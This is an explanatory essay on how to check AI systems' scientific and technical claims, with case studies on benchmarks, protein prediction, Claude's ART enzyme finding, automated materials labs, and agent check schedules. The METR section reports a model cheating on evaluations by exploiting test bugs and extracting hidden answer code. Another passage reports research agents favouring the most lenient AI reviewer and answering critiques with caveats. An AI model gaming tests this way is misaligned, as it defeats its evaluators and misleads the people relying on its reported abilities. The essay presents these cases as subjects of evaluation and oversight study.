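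Adding tests helps, but nobody can test everything. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Passing tests on a random sample of inputs can put a limit on how often the program fails, just as following up patients can put a limit on how often the system's answers are wrong. But it doesn't prove that the program gives the right output for any untested input.

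A proof that the program is correct would cover all 2⁶⁴ inputs. But the developer would still have to write down what "correct" means, and could mistranslate the rule about kidney function as easily as the pharmacy mistranslated its rule about stock.

### Correcting a flawed test

A test can also reject a correct program. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. An AI system receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and tries to fix the problem by changing the code. The fix counts if it passes a set of tests.

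In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models had often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Even if the other 362 tasks have no flaws, that is more than 16 per cent of the whole set, so a system that solved all 500 tasks correctly could score as low as 84 per cent. In another audit in 2026, OpenAI judged that about 30 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same type, were broken.

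A correct fix can fail a faulty test. Suppose the description requires an error message when a user leaves out the dose. One system's program displays "No dose given", but the test accepts only "Dose missing", a wording that isn't in the description. The program fails the test even though it does what the task required.

Revising that test is justified because the test demands something the task does not. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the test with the task, without knowing which systems passed. Deleting the test because a favoured system keeps failing it would be arbitrary, even if the test happened to be bad.

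Looking for benchmark flaws only among failed tasks biases the score, however good the individual corrections are. Suppose a system passes 400 of 500 tasks. Reviewers examine the 100 failures, find 40 correct solutions that the tests wrongly rejected, and raise the score to 440. If they also examined the 400 passes, they might find 30 wrong solutions that the tests had accepted, which would lower the score to 410. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks because models often failed them, which is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient. Benchmark corrections should therefore sample the passes as well.

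### What follows from the equations and what happens in the fluid

A mechanical check can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises without any new observation of the things the premises describe. For example, verifying the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean required no measurements of water.

In 1979, after mathematicians had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that such proofs rest on observation, because people have to trust that the machine ran correctly. He had a point, since someone who accepts the Riemann proof relies on having seen a screen that showed no errors. But this is an observation of the computer, and others can easily repeat it. Dozens of people have recompiled Alpöge's files, and a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection matched every one of the exported proof's more than 61 billion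 bytes.

Recompiling a proof can't show that its premises describe the world. OpenAI's theorem is that the equations allow a fluid's speed to grow without limit. OpenAI points out that a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the result identifies a point where the equations stop being a good model. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular flow ever comes near that point.

Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, long before anyone had proved it mathematically sound, because its predictions matched their measurements extremely closely. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of its soundness. Five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean version matched the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the official problem, called the proof a very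 important milestone but told Mint that it was unlikely to change how physicists work (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

A formal proof could show that a pharmacist's dosing program never returns more than 40 milligrams, whatever anyone types in. The proof would still hold if 40 milligrams were a lethal dose. Only evidence from people and animals that receive the drug can show whether it is.

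## Testing claims about the world by experiment

An experiment is a good external check on an AI system's claim if some possible result would count against the claim, the result comes from something the system did not produce, and the prediction does not influence how people interpret the data. One test of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, met these conditions unusually well.

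### Predicting structures that nobody has published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can measure the shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein and working out from the scattered rays where the atoms are. This can take years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

Its main test was CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. The organizers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose structures they have measured, or will soon measure, but have not published. Teams receive the sequences and submit predictions by a deadline. Assessors who don't know which team made which prediction then compare the predictions with the measured structures. Nobody can look up the measured structures in advance or use them to reinterpret a vague prediction afterward.

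The assessors' main score starts by laying the predicted structure over the measured one. Let P₁ be the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, and let P₂, P₄ and P₈ be the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

A prediction would score 89.5 if 70 per cent of its amino acids were within 1 ångström, 90 per cent within 2, 98 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. Its median error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

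The measurements weren't always fully independent of the predictions. Andrei Lupas's group in Tübingen had struggled for about a decade to interpret its X-ray data on one protein, and solved the structure quickly once it had AlphaFold's prediction. The data came from the protein itself, so they could still have contradicted the prediction. But a starting model can bias the structure built from it, especially when the data are weak, so agreement between the structure and the prediction is weaker evidence in such cases.

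AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted distances to nearby amino acids would match measured ones. A score above 90 counts as very high and one below 50 as very low. In DeepMind's 2021 predictions for human proteins, 58 per cent of amino acids scored above 70, and 36 per cent of all amino acids scored above 90. The score is the system's own output, but researchers can test it by comparing predictions with measured structures to see how often high scores go with large errors.

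In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tested AlphaFold's predictions against X-ray maps of 102 crystals. They had calculated the maps without using the published structures. A structure that matched its map perfectly would have a correlation of 1. The average was 0.86 for the published structures and 0.56 for the predictions. Typical predictions differed from the published structures by about 1 ångström, while two crystals of the same protein typically differed by 0.6. Even where AlphaFold's confidence scores were highest, its errors were about twice those of experimental structures, and roughly 10 per cent of those predictions had substantial errors. Terwilliger and colleagues recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

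These findings are compatible with AlphaFold's excellent results at CASP. A prediction can have the right overall fold while placing part of the protein a little too far to one side. That may not matter to a biologist who wants to know what family a protein belongs to, but it could mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit a narrow pocket. CASP also tested fewer than 100 proteins in 2020, while AlphaFold later predicted 200 million structures in a year, according to La Opinión. Anyone relying on one of those predictions should ask whether CASP tested similar proteins.

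New protein designs need a different kind of test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes an experiment in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that two of the targets came from recent competitions, so that Claude could not rely on successful designs in its training data or online. This serves much the same purpose as CASP's unpublished structures. Adaptyv Bio, which runs those competitions, describes automated laboratories as turning digital designs into physical measurements. Measuring whether a binder sticks to its target is the right test of whether it binds but a weak test of whether it treats a disease, since a protein can bind well in a dish and break down in the body within minutes.

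### Claude's search for new enzymes

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives the details from Anthropic's preprint, which had not been peer reviewed.

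Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. In each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

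One agent made the discovery during a side investigation, when it was reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme's gene and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for gene editing. The new system, which Anthropic named ART (array-associated reverse transcriptase), consists of the enzyme's gene, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a short DNA repeat.

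The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. The new finding, according to Anthropic, is that the repeats and the partner protein, whose function is unknown, belong with the enzyme.

A search this large will find some odd patterns by chance. If each of 3,564 places had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an equally striking pattern for no biological reason, the agents would expect to find three or four. Inspecting the same stretch of DNA again can confirm that the repeats are there, but showing that they do anything requires data that played no part in the discovery.

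Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two experiments that gave Anthropic such data. In the first, published in 2022, other researchers recorded the RNA that bacteria produced while a phage called SA1 infected them. Those researchers were not studying ART, so a wish to find it could not have influenced their measurements. Their data contained many short RNAs from the repeats, which Constantin reports made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. In the second, Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, and again found short RNAs. If the repeats had produced no RNA in either experiment, the idea that ART works through RNA would have been in serious doubt.

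| Claim | Evidence by late September 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An array of repeats lies beside the enzyme's gene | DNA sequences that anyone can inspect | Observed |
| The array produces short RNAs | RNA from infected bacteria and from *E. coli* | Observed |
| The enzyme copies RNA into DNA | Its resemblance to known reverse transcriptases | Inferred |
| The enzyme uses the array's RNAs | The position of the genes and the amount of RNA | Inferred |
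| The system can edit genes | Its resemblance to systems that cut, copy or paste DNA | Conjecture |
| The system performs some task for the virus | No direct test | Unknown |

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude discovered the system "autonomously". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, went further, writing that Anthropic suspects it "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". He hedged honestly with the word "suspect", but shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Scripps News quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who called the results very interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing. When Anthropic revised its web page on 28 October, it still described the system's function as unknown.

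More data of the same kind wouldn't strengthen the inferred claims much, because an array could produce plenty of RNA that the enzyme never acts on. It would be better to purify the enzyme, give it the short RNAs and look for matching DNA. The scientists would also need to run the test with a disabled copy of the enzyme. If DNA appeared there too, something else in the tube would be making it. If no DNA appeared in either tube, they would need to test a reverse transcriptase known to work, to check whether the conditions were suitable. Even a clear success would establish only what the enzyme can do in a tube. To learn what ART does for the virus, someone would have to remove it and see how infection changes.

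### Whether two teams found it independently

Days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The group calls them "jumbotrons" because they occur in unusually large phages. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and in 2023 a company he had advised filed a patent application covering them that lists him as a co-inventor. He says his group identified the associated RNA array and protein more than a year before the announcement. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, adds that another scientist, Seth Shipman, said he had been discussing the systems with Mestre for years.

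Mestre's group had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude. Over about three years, the group used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to the transcripts.

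Mestre accepts that he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that a more plausible explanation is that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. There is some support for this. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and did not publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. But none of this shows that anyone steered Claude towards ART, and separate groups often reach the same result.

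If the two groups worked independently, Mestre's claim is good news for the biology, because two teams noticed the same arrangement. If Claude's report derived from his, the second finding adds little. Suppose an independent team would report the arrangement 60 per cent of the time if it is a real biological system, and 3 per cent of the time if it is an accident of the sequence. The second report then multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.6/0.03, or 20. Now let c be the chance that the second team was simply repeating the first, in which case it would report the arrangement whether or not it was real. The ratio becomes

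[c + (1 − c) × 0.6] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.03].

| Chance that the second report copies the first | Factor by which it multiplies the odds |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 20 |
| 10% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1 |

A 10 per cent chance of copying removes most of the second report's value, so vague assurances about training data are a problem even for someone who doesn't care who gets the credit.

But copying a conclusion is different from following a lead. Even if something in Mestre's drafts led Claude to look in the right place, the repeats would still be in the DNA, and the test in *E. coli* could still have failed. The claim that Claude found the system on its own would lose most of its support, but nearly all the support for the claim that the array produces RNA would remain. The same distinction applies to the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof.

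Independent checks also need independent data. Mestre says his group analysed the same 2022 experiment about a year before Anthropic did. If those samples were contaminated, they would mislead even two honest teams that never communicated. The *E. coli* result is therefore stronger corroboration than a second analysis of the SA1 data. However, it shows only that the array can produce RNA in that bacterium, and a natural infection may be different.

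Anthropic could test the worry about training by giving the same brief to a model whose training data ended before Mestre's first conversation with Claude. If that model also found ART, his drafts could not have been necessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model may be less capable. This experiment would not address the question of human direction, but publishing the prompts and the agents' logs would help with that.

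### Software that recognized its own predictions

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in Nature that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, in 17 days. Its software chose target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable and used models trained on published papers to propose recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Other software then identified the products from those measurements. An attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

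The X-ray measurements were observations of real powders, but a powder's X-ray pattern is a row of peaks, and a person or program has to decide which crystal structure produced them. The usual method is to propose a structure, calculate the pattern it would give, and adjust its details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. If the fit is loose, nearly any similar structure can look acceptable.

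In a 2024 paper in PRX Energy, Josh Leeman and colleagues examined 43 of the reported products, two more than the headline figure, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the fits were poor, and some of the compounds were already known. The most common problem was disorder. The calculations had predicted ordered compounds, in which each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in many real materials two metals share the same positions more or less at random. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

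An ordered compound and its disordered relative can have nearly the same strong peaks. Ordering typically shows up as a few extra peaks, which may be weak. If the strong peaks match the prediction for 95 per cent of ordered samples and 90 per cent of disordered ones, a match multiplies the odds that the product is ordered by only 1.06. If the extra peaks are visible in 80 per cent of ordered samples and 2 per cent of disordered ones, seeing them multiplies the odds by 40, and failing to see them cuts the odds to about a fifth of their previous value. A program that reports only how well the whole pattern fits can give a high score to a sample that lacks the extra peaks.

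The result also depends on which structures the program can choose from. If its list contains the predicted ordered compound but leaves out the disordered one, it may choose the prediction simply because nothing else on the list fits better. In that case, the prediction has influenced how the data are interpreted. The remedy is to include the strongest rivals on the list and have a crystallographer who doesn't know the target interpret a sample of the patterns.

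Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a human could analyze these samples better, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair description of an engineering project, but the paper also claimed new compounds, and that claim depends on the analysis. Leeman and colleagues called for better software for interpreting X-ray patterns and better ways to predict disorder; they didn't conclude that automated laboratories are useless.

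### Predicted crystals and what counts as new

On the same day as the A-Lab paper, DeepMind published GNoME, a system that predicts crystals. It generated about 2.2 million structures, which DeepMind called equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge. DeepMind listed roughly 380,000 of them as the most stable and so the most promising to make in a laboratory.

A compound is called "stable" here if, by calculation, no mixture of other known substances with the same overall composition has lower energy. Suppose a predicted compound has a calculated energy of −1.20 electronvolts per atom, and the lowest-energy known mixture has −1.15. The compound counts as stable, by a margin of 0.05 electronvolts per atom. If someone later finds a mixture at −1.25, the compound no longer counts as stable, although its own energy hasn't changed. The calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero and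 usually an ordered structure. It gives researchers a reason to try making the compound, but doesn't show that they can.

DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is evidence for the predictions, because those laboratories had not set out to confirm GNoME. But 736 is about 1 in 500 of the listed structures, and there is no corresponding count of failures. Chemists also tend to make compounds they already expect to work. A fairer test would give an outside laboratory 100 entries chosen at random and 100 known compounds, without saying which are which. If the laboratory made 90 of the known compounds and 40 of the predicted ones, poor technique would be unlikely to explain the difference. Failing to make a particular compound would not prove that it cannot exist, since the recipe may have been wrong.

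In a 2024 article in Chemistry of Materials, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two chemists at the University of California, examined a random sample of the predictions. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many were simple adaptations of known materials, and others contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which few chemists would want in a product. La Opinión reports that they wanted chemists to examine the results much more thoroughly, though they did not reject the method.

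DeepMind rejects the criticism. It says it checked whether each compound was new. It also says a structure shouldn't be dismissed for looking familiar, because many useful materials, including phone components and sunscreens, came from swapping a single atom in an existing material.

DeepMind has a point about single atoms, but that doesn't answer the question of credibility. Both sides use "new" for several claims that need different evidence. A database search can show that nobody has listed a composition before. Showing that the compound exists takes synthesis and careful X-ray analysis, and showing that it is useful takes a measurement of its properties. A predicted crystal can be new but impossible to make. According to its critics, the A-Lab made real materials that were already known. ART may turn out to be a real system that another group found first.

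### A trial that fits the claim

The pharmacist claims that drugs A and B, taken together for 30 days, cause serious bleeding in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Suppose a hospital plans a trial with 3,000 patients and decides in advance that seven or more serious bleeds will count against the claim. Seven or more would occur only about 3 per cent of the time if the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, but about 95 per cent of the time if it were 4 in 1,000. The trial is therefore likely to detect a bleeding rate four times the limit given in the system's output.

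A trial of 3,000 patients is much worse at confirming the claim than at refuting it. If three patients bleed, the observed rate is 1 in 1,000, but rates up to about 2.6 in 1,000 are still plausible at the 95 per cent level. The trial could support the claim only if nobody bled, and the chance of that would be 22 per cent even if the true rate were half the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. With 12,000 patients, six or fewer bleeds would be enough, and the chance of that would be about 61 per cent at the same true rate. A hospital that can enrol only 3,000 patients should expect to refute the claim or leave it open.

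The hospital must also decide who counts the bleeds. A doctor who knows that the system predicted safety may record a borderline case as minor, so the reviewers shouldn't know what it predicted. Using the same AI system to read the patients' notes would be worse. Suppose it misses 40 per cent of serious bleeds, perhaps because it attributes them to aspirin. At a true rate of 4 in 1,000, the trial's chance of recording seven or more falls from 95 to 58 per cent, and no one could tell from the results that bleeds had been missed. The hospital can test for this before the trial by having the system read notes from patients whose bleeding doctors have confirmed.

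## Measuring what a check is worth and how often to apply it

The hospital should measure how often any check passes true claims and how often it passes false ones before relying on it. Even when a check does well on both measures, most of the claims it passes can be false if few claims were true to begin with, or if the system could keep trying until each one passed.

### The base rate

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 claims about drug combinations, and 10 per cent of them (the base rate) are true. A hospital's check passes 95 per cent of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones.

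| Claim | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| False | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 claims that pass, only 95 (68 per cent) are true. The check passes few of the false claims, but there are nine times as many false claims as true ones.

The hospital won't usually know the base rate but can estimate it from the share of claims that pass. If b is the base rate and r is the share that pass, then r = 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b), so b = (r − 0.05)/0.9. When 14 per cent pass, b is 10 per cent. If only 6 per cent of the next batch pass, b is about 1 per cent, and fewer than one in five of the passing claims are true. This estimate assumes the check has the same error rates on the new claims as on the claims the hospital used to measure those rates.

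### Trying until something passes

Suppose the system can submit each claim up to 20 times, and the hospital accepts any claim that passes once. A false claim fails all 20 attempts with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36 per cent, so it is accepted about 64 per cent of the time. About 577 of the 900 false claims are accepted, along with nearly all of the 100 true ones. The share of accepted claims that are true falls from 68 to about 15 per cent.

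| Base rate | True among passes, 1 attempt | True among passes, up to 20 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 16% | 2% |
| 10% | 68% | 15% |
| 50% | 95% | 61% |

This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, as they might be if each one used records from different patients. If the check always gives the same verdict on the same claim, only 45 false claims pass, however often it is repeated. Rewording a claim for an AI reviewer probably falls between these two cases. The hospital can estimate how independent the attempts are by taking some claims it knows to be false and submitting each one 20 times.

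One remedy is to count both attempts and passes. A true claim would pass about 19 attempts out of 20, so a claim that passed only once in 20 is almost certainly false, which a reader couldn't tell from a report that it "passed". If the hospital must accept a claim after a single pass, it can make the check stricter. A check that passes only 0.25 per cent of false claims per attempt would let through about 5 per cent of them if each had 20 attempts, though it may also reject more true claims.

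The other remedy is to keep a second check unused until the end. If the 677 accepted claims each get one attempt at an independent check with the same error rates, about 95 true claims and 29 false ones pass, and the share that are true rises to 77 per cent. The system must not use the result to revise a rejected claim and try again, because the second check would then become part of the same cycle of repeated attempts.

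*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* shows why researchers should report every attempt. According to *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты и всё* (2026), the researchers wanted to see whether AI agents could reproduce published results in astronomy. In one case they fixed 12 ways of analysing the same data in advance and ran them all. The estimates of a distance scale ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years), and only one matched the published value of about 2.70. If an agent had tried the analyses in turn and reported only the match, the result would have looked like a successful reproduction.

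Choosing the most favourable of several checks has much the same effect as repeating one. If four independent checks each pass 5 per cent of false claims, a false claim has about a 19 per cent chance of passing at least one. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents spent up to six days on research questions from two unpublished papers and used several AI tools to review their drafts. The agents relied too heavily on the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both of the agents' versions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the AI reviews raised many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

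### What counts as passing

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a pass. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, tried to measure this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

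METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | What the estimate describes |
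|---|---:|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | Completing tasks within the rules |
| Discard them | 71 hours | Completing tasks in the runs where the model didn't cheat |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Getting a passing result by any means |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The estimate can also be too high, because METR counts any cheating it fails to detect as success.

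Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 95 per cent interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has an interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

A company could still quote whichever figure suited it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR itself judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, basing this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

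The right marking rule depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a dosing system finds the expected answer in a hidden file. That run is a failure if the claim is that the system can work out a safe dose, but a success if the claim is that it can get around access restrictions. The hospital should choose the rule before it sees the scores, for the same reason that it should count attempts.

The worth of a check also depends on who could have stopped its result from being published. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and that the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

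### How long a system can run unchecked

Many AI agents work through long chains of steps, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Li and colleagues, who showed that a monitor can't settle a question its record leaves open, also derived a limit on how many steps should pass between outside checks.

Suppose each step is right with probability at least p, given that all the steps before it were right. A run of L steps is then entirely right with probability at least pᴸ. The hospital chooses a target t for this probability and requires pᴸ ≥ t. Taking logarithms gives L ln p ≥ ln t. Since ln p is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

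L ≤ ln t / ln p.

Rounding the ratio down gives the longest run that meets the target. With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the ratio is 13.5, so the limit is 13 steps. With p = 0.99 and the same t, the limit is 68 steps.

| Reliability of each step | Target 50% | Target 90% | Target 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 13 steps | 2 steps | 0 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |

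A zero means that even one step is too unreliable to meet the target. A target of 50 per cent is very weak for drug safety, because the work could reach the check with a mistake in it nearly half the time. The derivation does not require errors to be independent, since p is conditional on the earlier steps being right. A step can include the system's own retries. For example, a coding agent's cycle of editing a program, testing it and trying again can count as one step.

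How much risk remains depends on the quality of the checks. Suppose a check finds and fixes a wrong result with probability at least q and never spoils a right one. A segment of L steps is then right after the check with probability at least pᴸ + (1 − pᴸ)q. If a task needs k checks, the probability R that at least one of them leaves an error satisfies

R ≤ 1 − [pᴸ + (1 − pᴸ)q]ᵏ.

For a 100-step task with p = 0.95, q = 0.99 and eight checks, one at least every 13 steps, the bound is 3.83 per cent. If q is 0.8, the same schedule gives a bound of 56 per cent.

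A single check at the end of the 100 steps has a bound of only 0.99 per cent, but Li and colleagues warn against using the two bounds to rank the schedules, so the lower bound doesn't show that the other seven checks are harmful. The eight-check bound covers an error left by any of the checks, even if a later check repairs it, while the single-check bound covers only errors that remain at the end. The comparison also uses the same q for both schedules, although a reviewer with 100 steps to read will probably miss more than a reviewer with 13. A final check also can't undo a dose that a nurse has already given, so Li and colleagues want a check before any serious irreversible action, wherever it falls in the schedule.

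### Why the hospital has to measure p itself

The spacing between checks is very sensitive to p. If the hospital assumes 99 per cent but the true figure in its wards is 95 per cent, only about 3 per cent of 68-step runs will be free of errors. A vendor may have measured p on easier tasks or defined a step differently. To show that p is at least 99 per cent, the hospital would need to check about 300 representative steps and find no errors, by the rule of three.

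Average accuracy can also mislead. If a system is right on 99 per cent of routine steps but only 90 per cent of steps that adjust a dose for kidney failure, a run of dose-adjustment steps should be no longer than 6 to keep at least a 50 per cent chance that every step is right. The value of q should also be measured locally, with the reviewers who will do the checking and the time they will have.

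Published time horizons can give a rough starting point. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, METR put the 50 per cent horizon at about 55 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon at about 20. If the model were equally reliable in every minute of work, the 50 per cent horizon would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 18 minutes, so a constant p is a reasonable approximation there. But those were software tasks, and the figures include the model's recovery from its own mistakes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the hospital's spacing would be more than 20 times as long if it used the estimate that counts cheating as success rather than failure.

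### People as checkers

Hospitals often plan to have a person check the AI's output. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the combinations did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

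Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a pharmacist working alone would get 80. The pharmacist reviews the system's answers, corrects 6 of the 10 wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 8 of the 90 right ones. Together they get 88 right, which is better than the pharmacist alone but worse than the system alone.

The review may still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of mistake can have very different costs. Suppose all ten of the system's errors were dangerous combinations marked "safe", and the eight correct answers the pharmacist changed were safe combinations now marked "dangerous". The review then cuts dangerous approvals from ten to four. If reviewing costs $10 an answer and each needless refusal costs $200, the total is $2,600. The review is therefore worth its cost if preventing one dangerous approval is worth more than about $430, and preventing a serious bleed is surely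 worth far more.

Li and colleagues' bound on risk doesn't apply to this pharmacist because it assumes that checks never overturn right answers. To use it, a hospital has to count the right answers its reviewers overturn as well as the wrong ones they miss.

The meta-analysis also averages over many tasks and systems, so it can't show whether pharmacist review helps at a particular hospital. The hospital can find out by marking answers to the same set of questions from the system alone, from the pharmacists alone, and from the pharmacists after they have seen the system's answers.

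### AI systems that read papers

AI reviewers are cheap enough to use much more often. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a preprint that repeated a 2008 study in which 607 people reviewed reports of clinical trials without knowing that the researchers had planted errors in them. The human reviewers found 27 per cent of the errors, while Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 15 language models, found 96 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people because nobody had asked them to list every error, and some may have stopped after finding one serious enough to reject the paper.

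A reviewer should be judged on its false alarms as well as its detection rate, since a program that flagged every sentence would find all the errors. If 5 of the 100 passages in a trial report contain an error, a model that finds 96 per cent of the errors and also flags 10 per cent of the sound passages will raise about 14 flags, and only a third of them will mark real errors. The model could still be worth using if a person can check each flag in a few minutes.

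Counts of errors in the literature have the same weakness. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Qazinform reports that the average at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Some of the mistakes the model detected may be false alarms. If there were one false alarm per paper in both years, the real increase would be 75 per cent instead of 55. If false alarms became more common, perhaps because papers grew longer, the real increase would be smaller.

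*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviews with citations and acceptance decisions. Given pairs of papers, the best system picked the one that ranked higher on those measures 83 per cent of the time. But a paper can be accepted and widely cited and still be wrong, so this result doesn't show how well the systems detect false claims.

### When an AI system fails to reproduce a result

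Rerunning a paper's experiments is a stronger test than reading it. In July 2026 SAI Labs, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published the results of trying to do this for all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI's software downloaded each paper's code, models and data where it could, ran the experiments, and compared the results with the paper's claims. It completed 105 full reproduction runs. According to Inc. Russia, of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the software reproduced more than 40 per cent of the claims in 34 and more than 80 per cent in only 8.

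Here too the result depends on the marking rule. SAI reproduced 28 to 30 per cent of the claims in the median paper. The median rose to 42 to 50 per cent when SAI left out experiments that its software never ran, stopped early or could not run for lack of hardware. The lower figure measures how much SAI confirmed, and neither figure is the share of claims that are true. SAI also has an interest in the result because it develops its own reviewing tool.

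Some failures were clearly the papers' fault, such as those caused by missing files or broken code. Four papers relied on AI models that are no longer available. In other cases the agent may have been at fault. In the astronomy study, for example, the paper stated the correction needed to reproduce its distance, but the agents didn't see how it affected the result until they had run the analysis.

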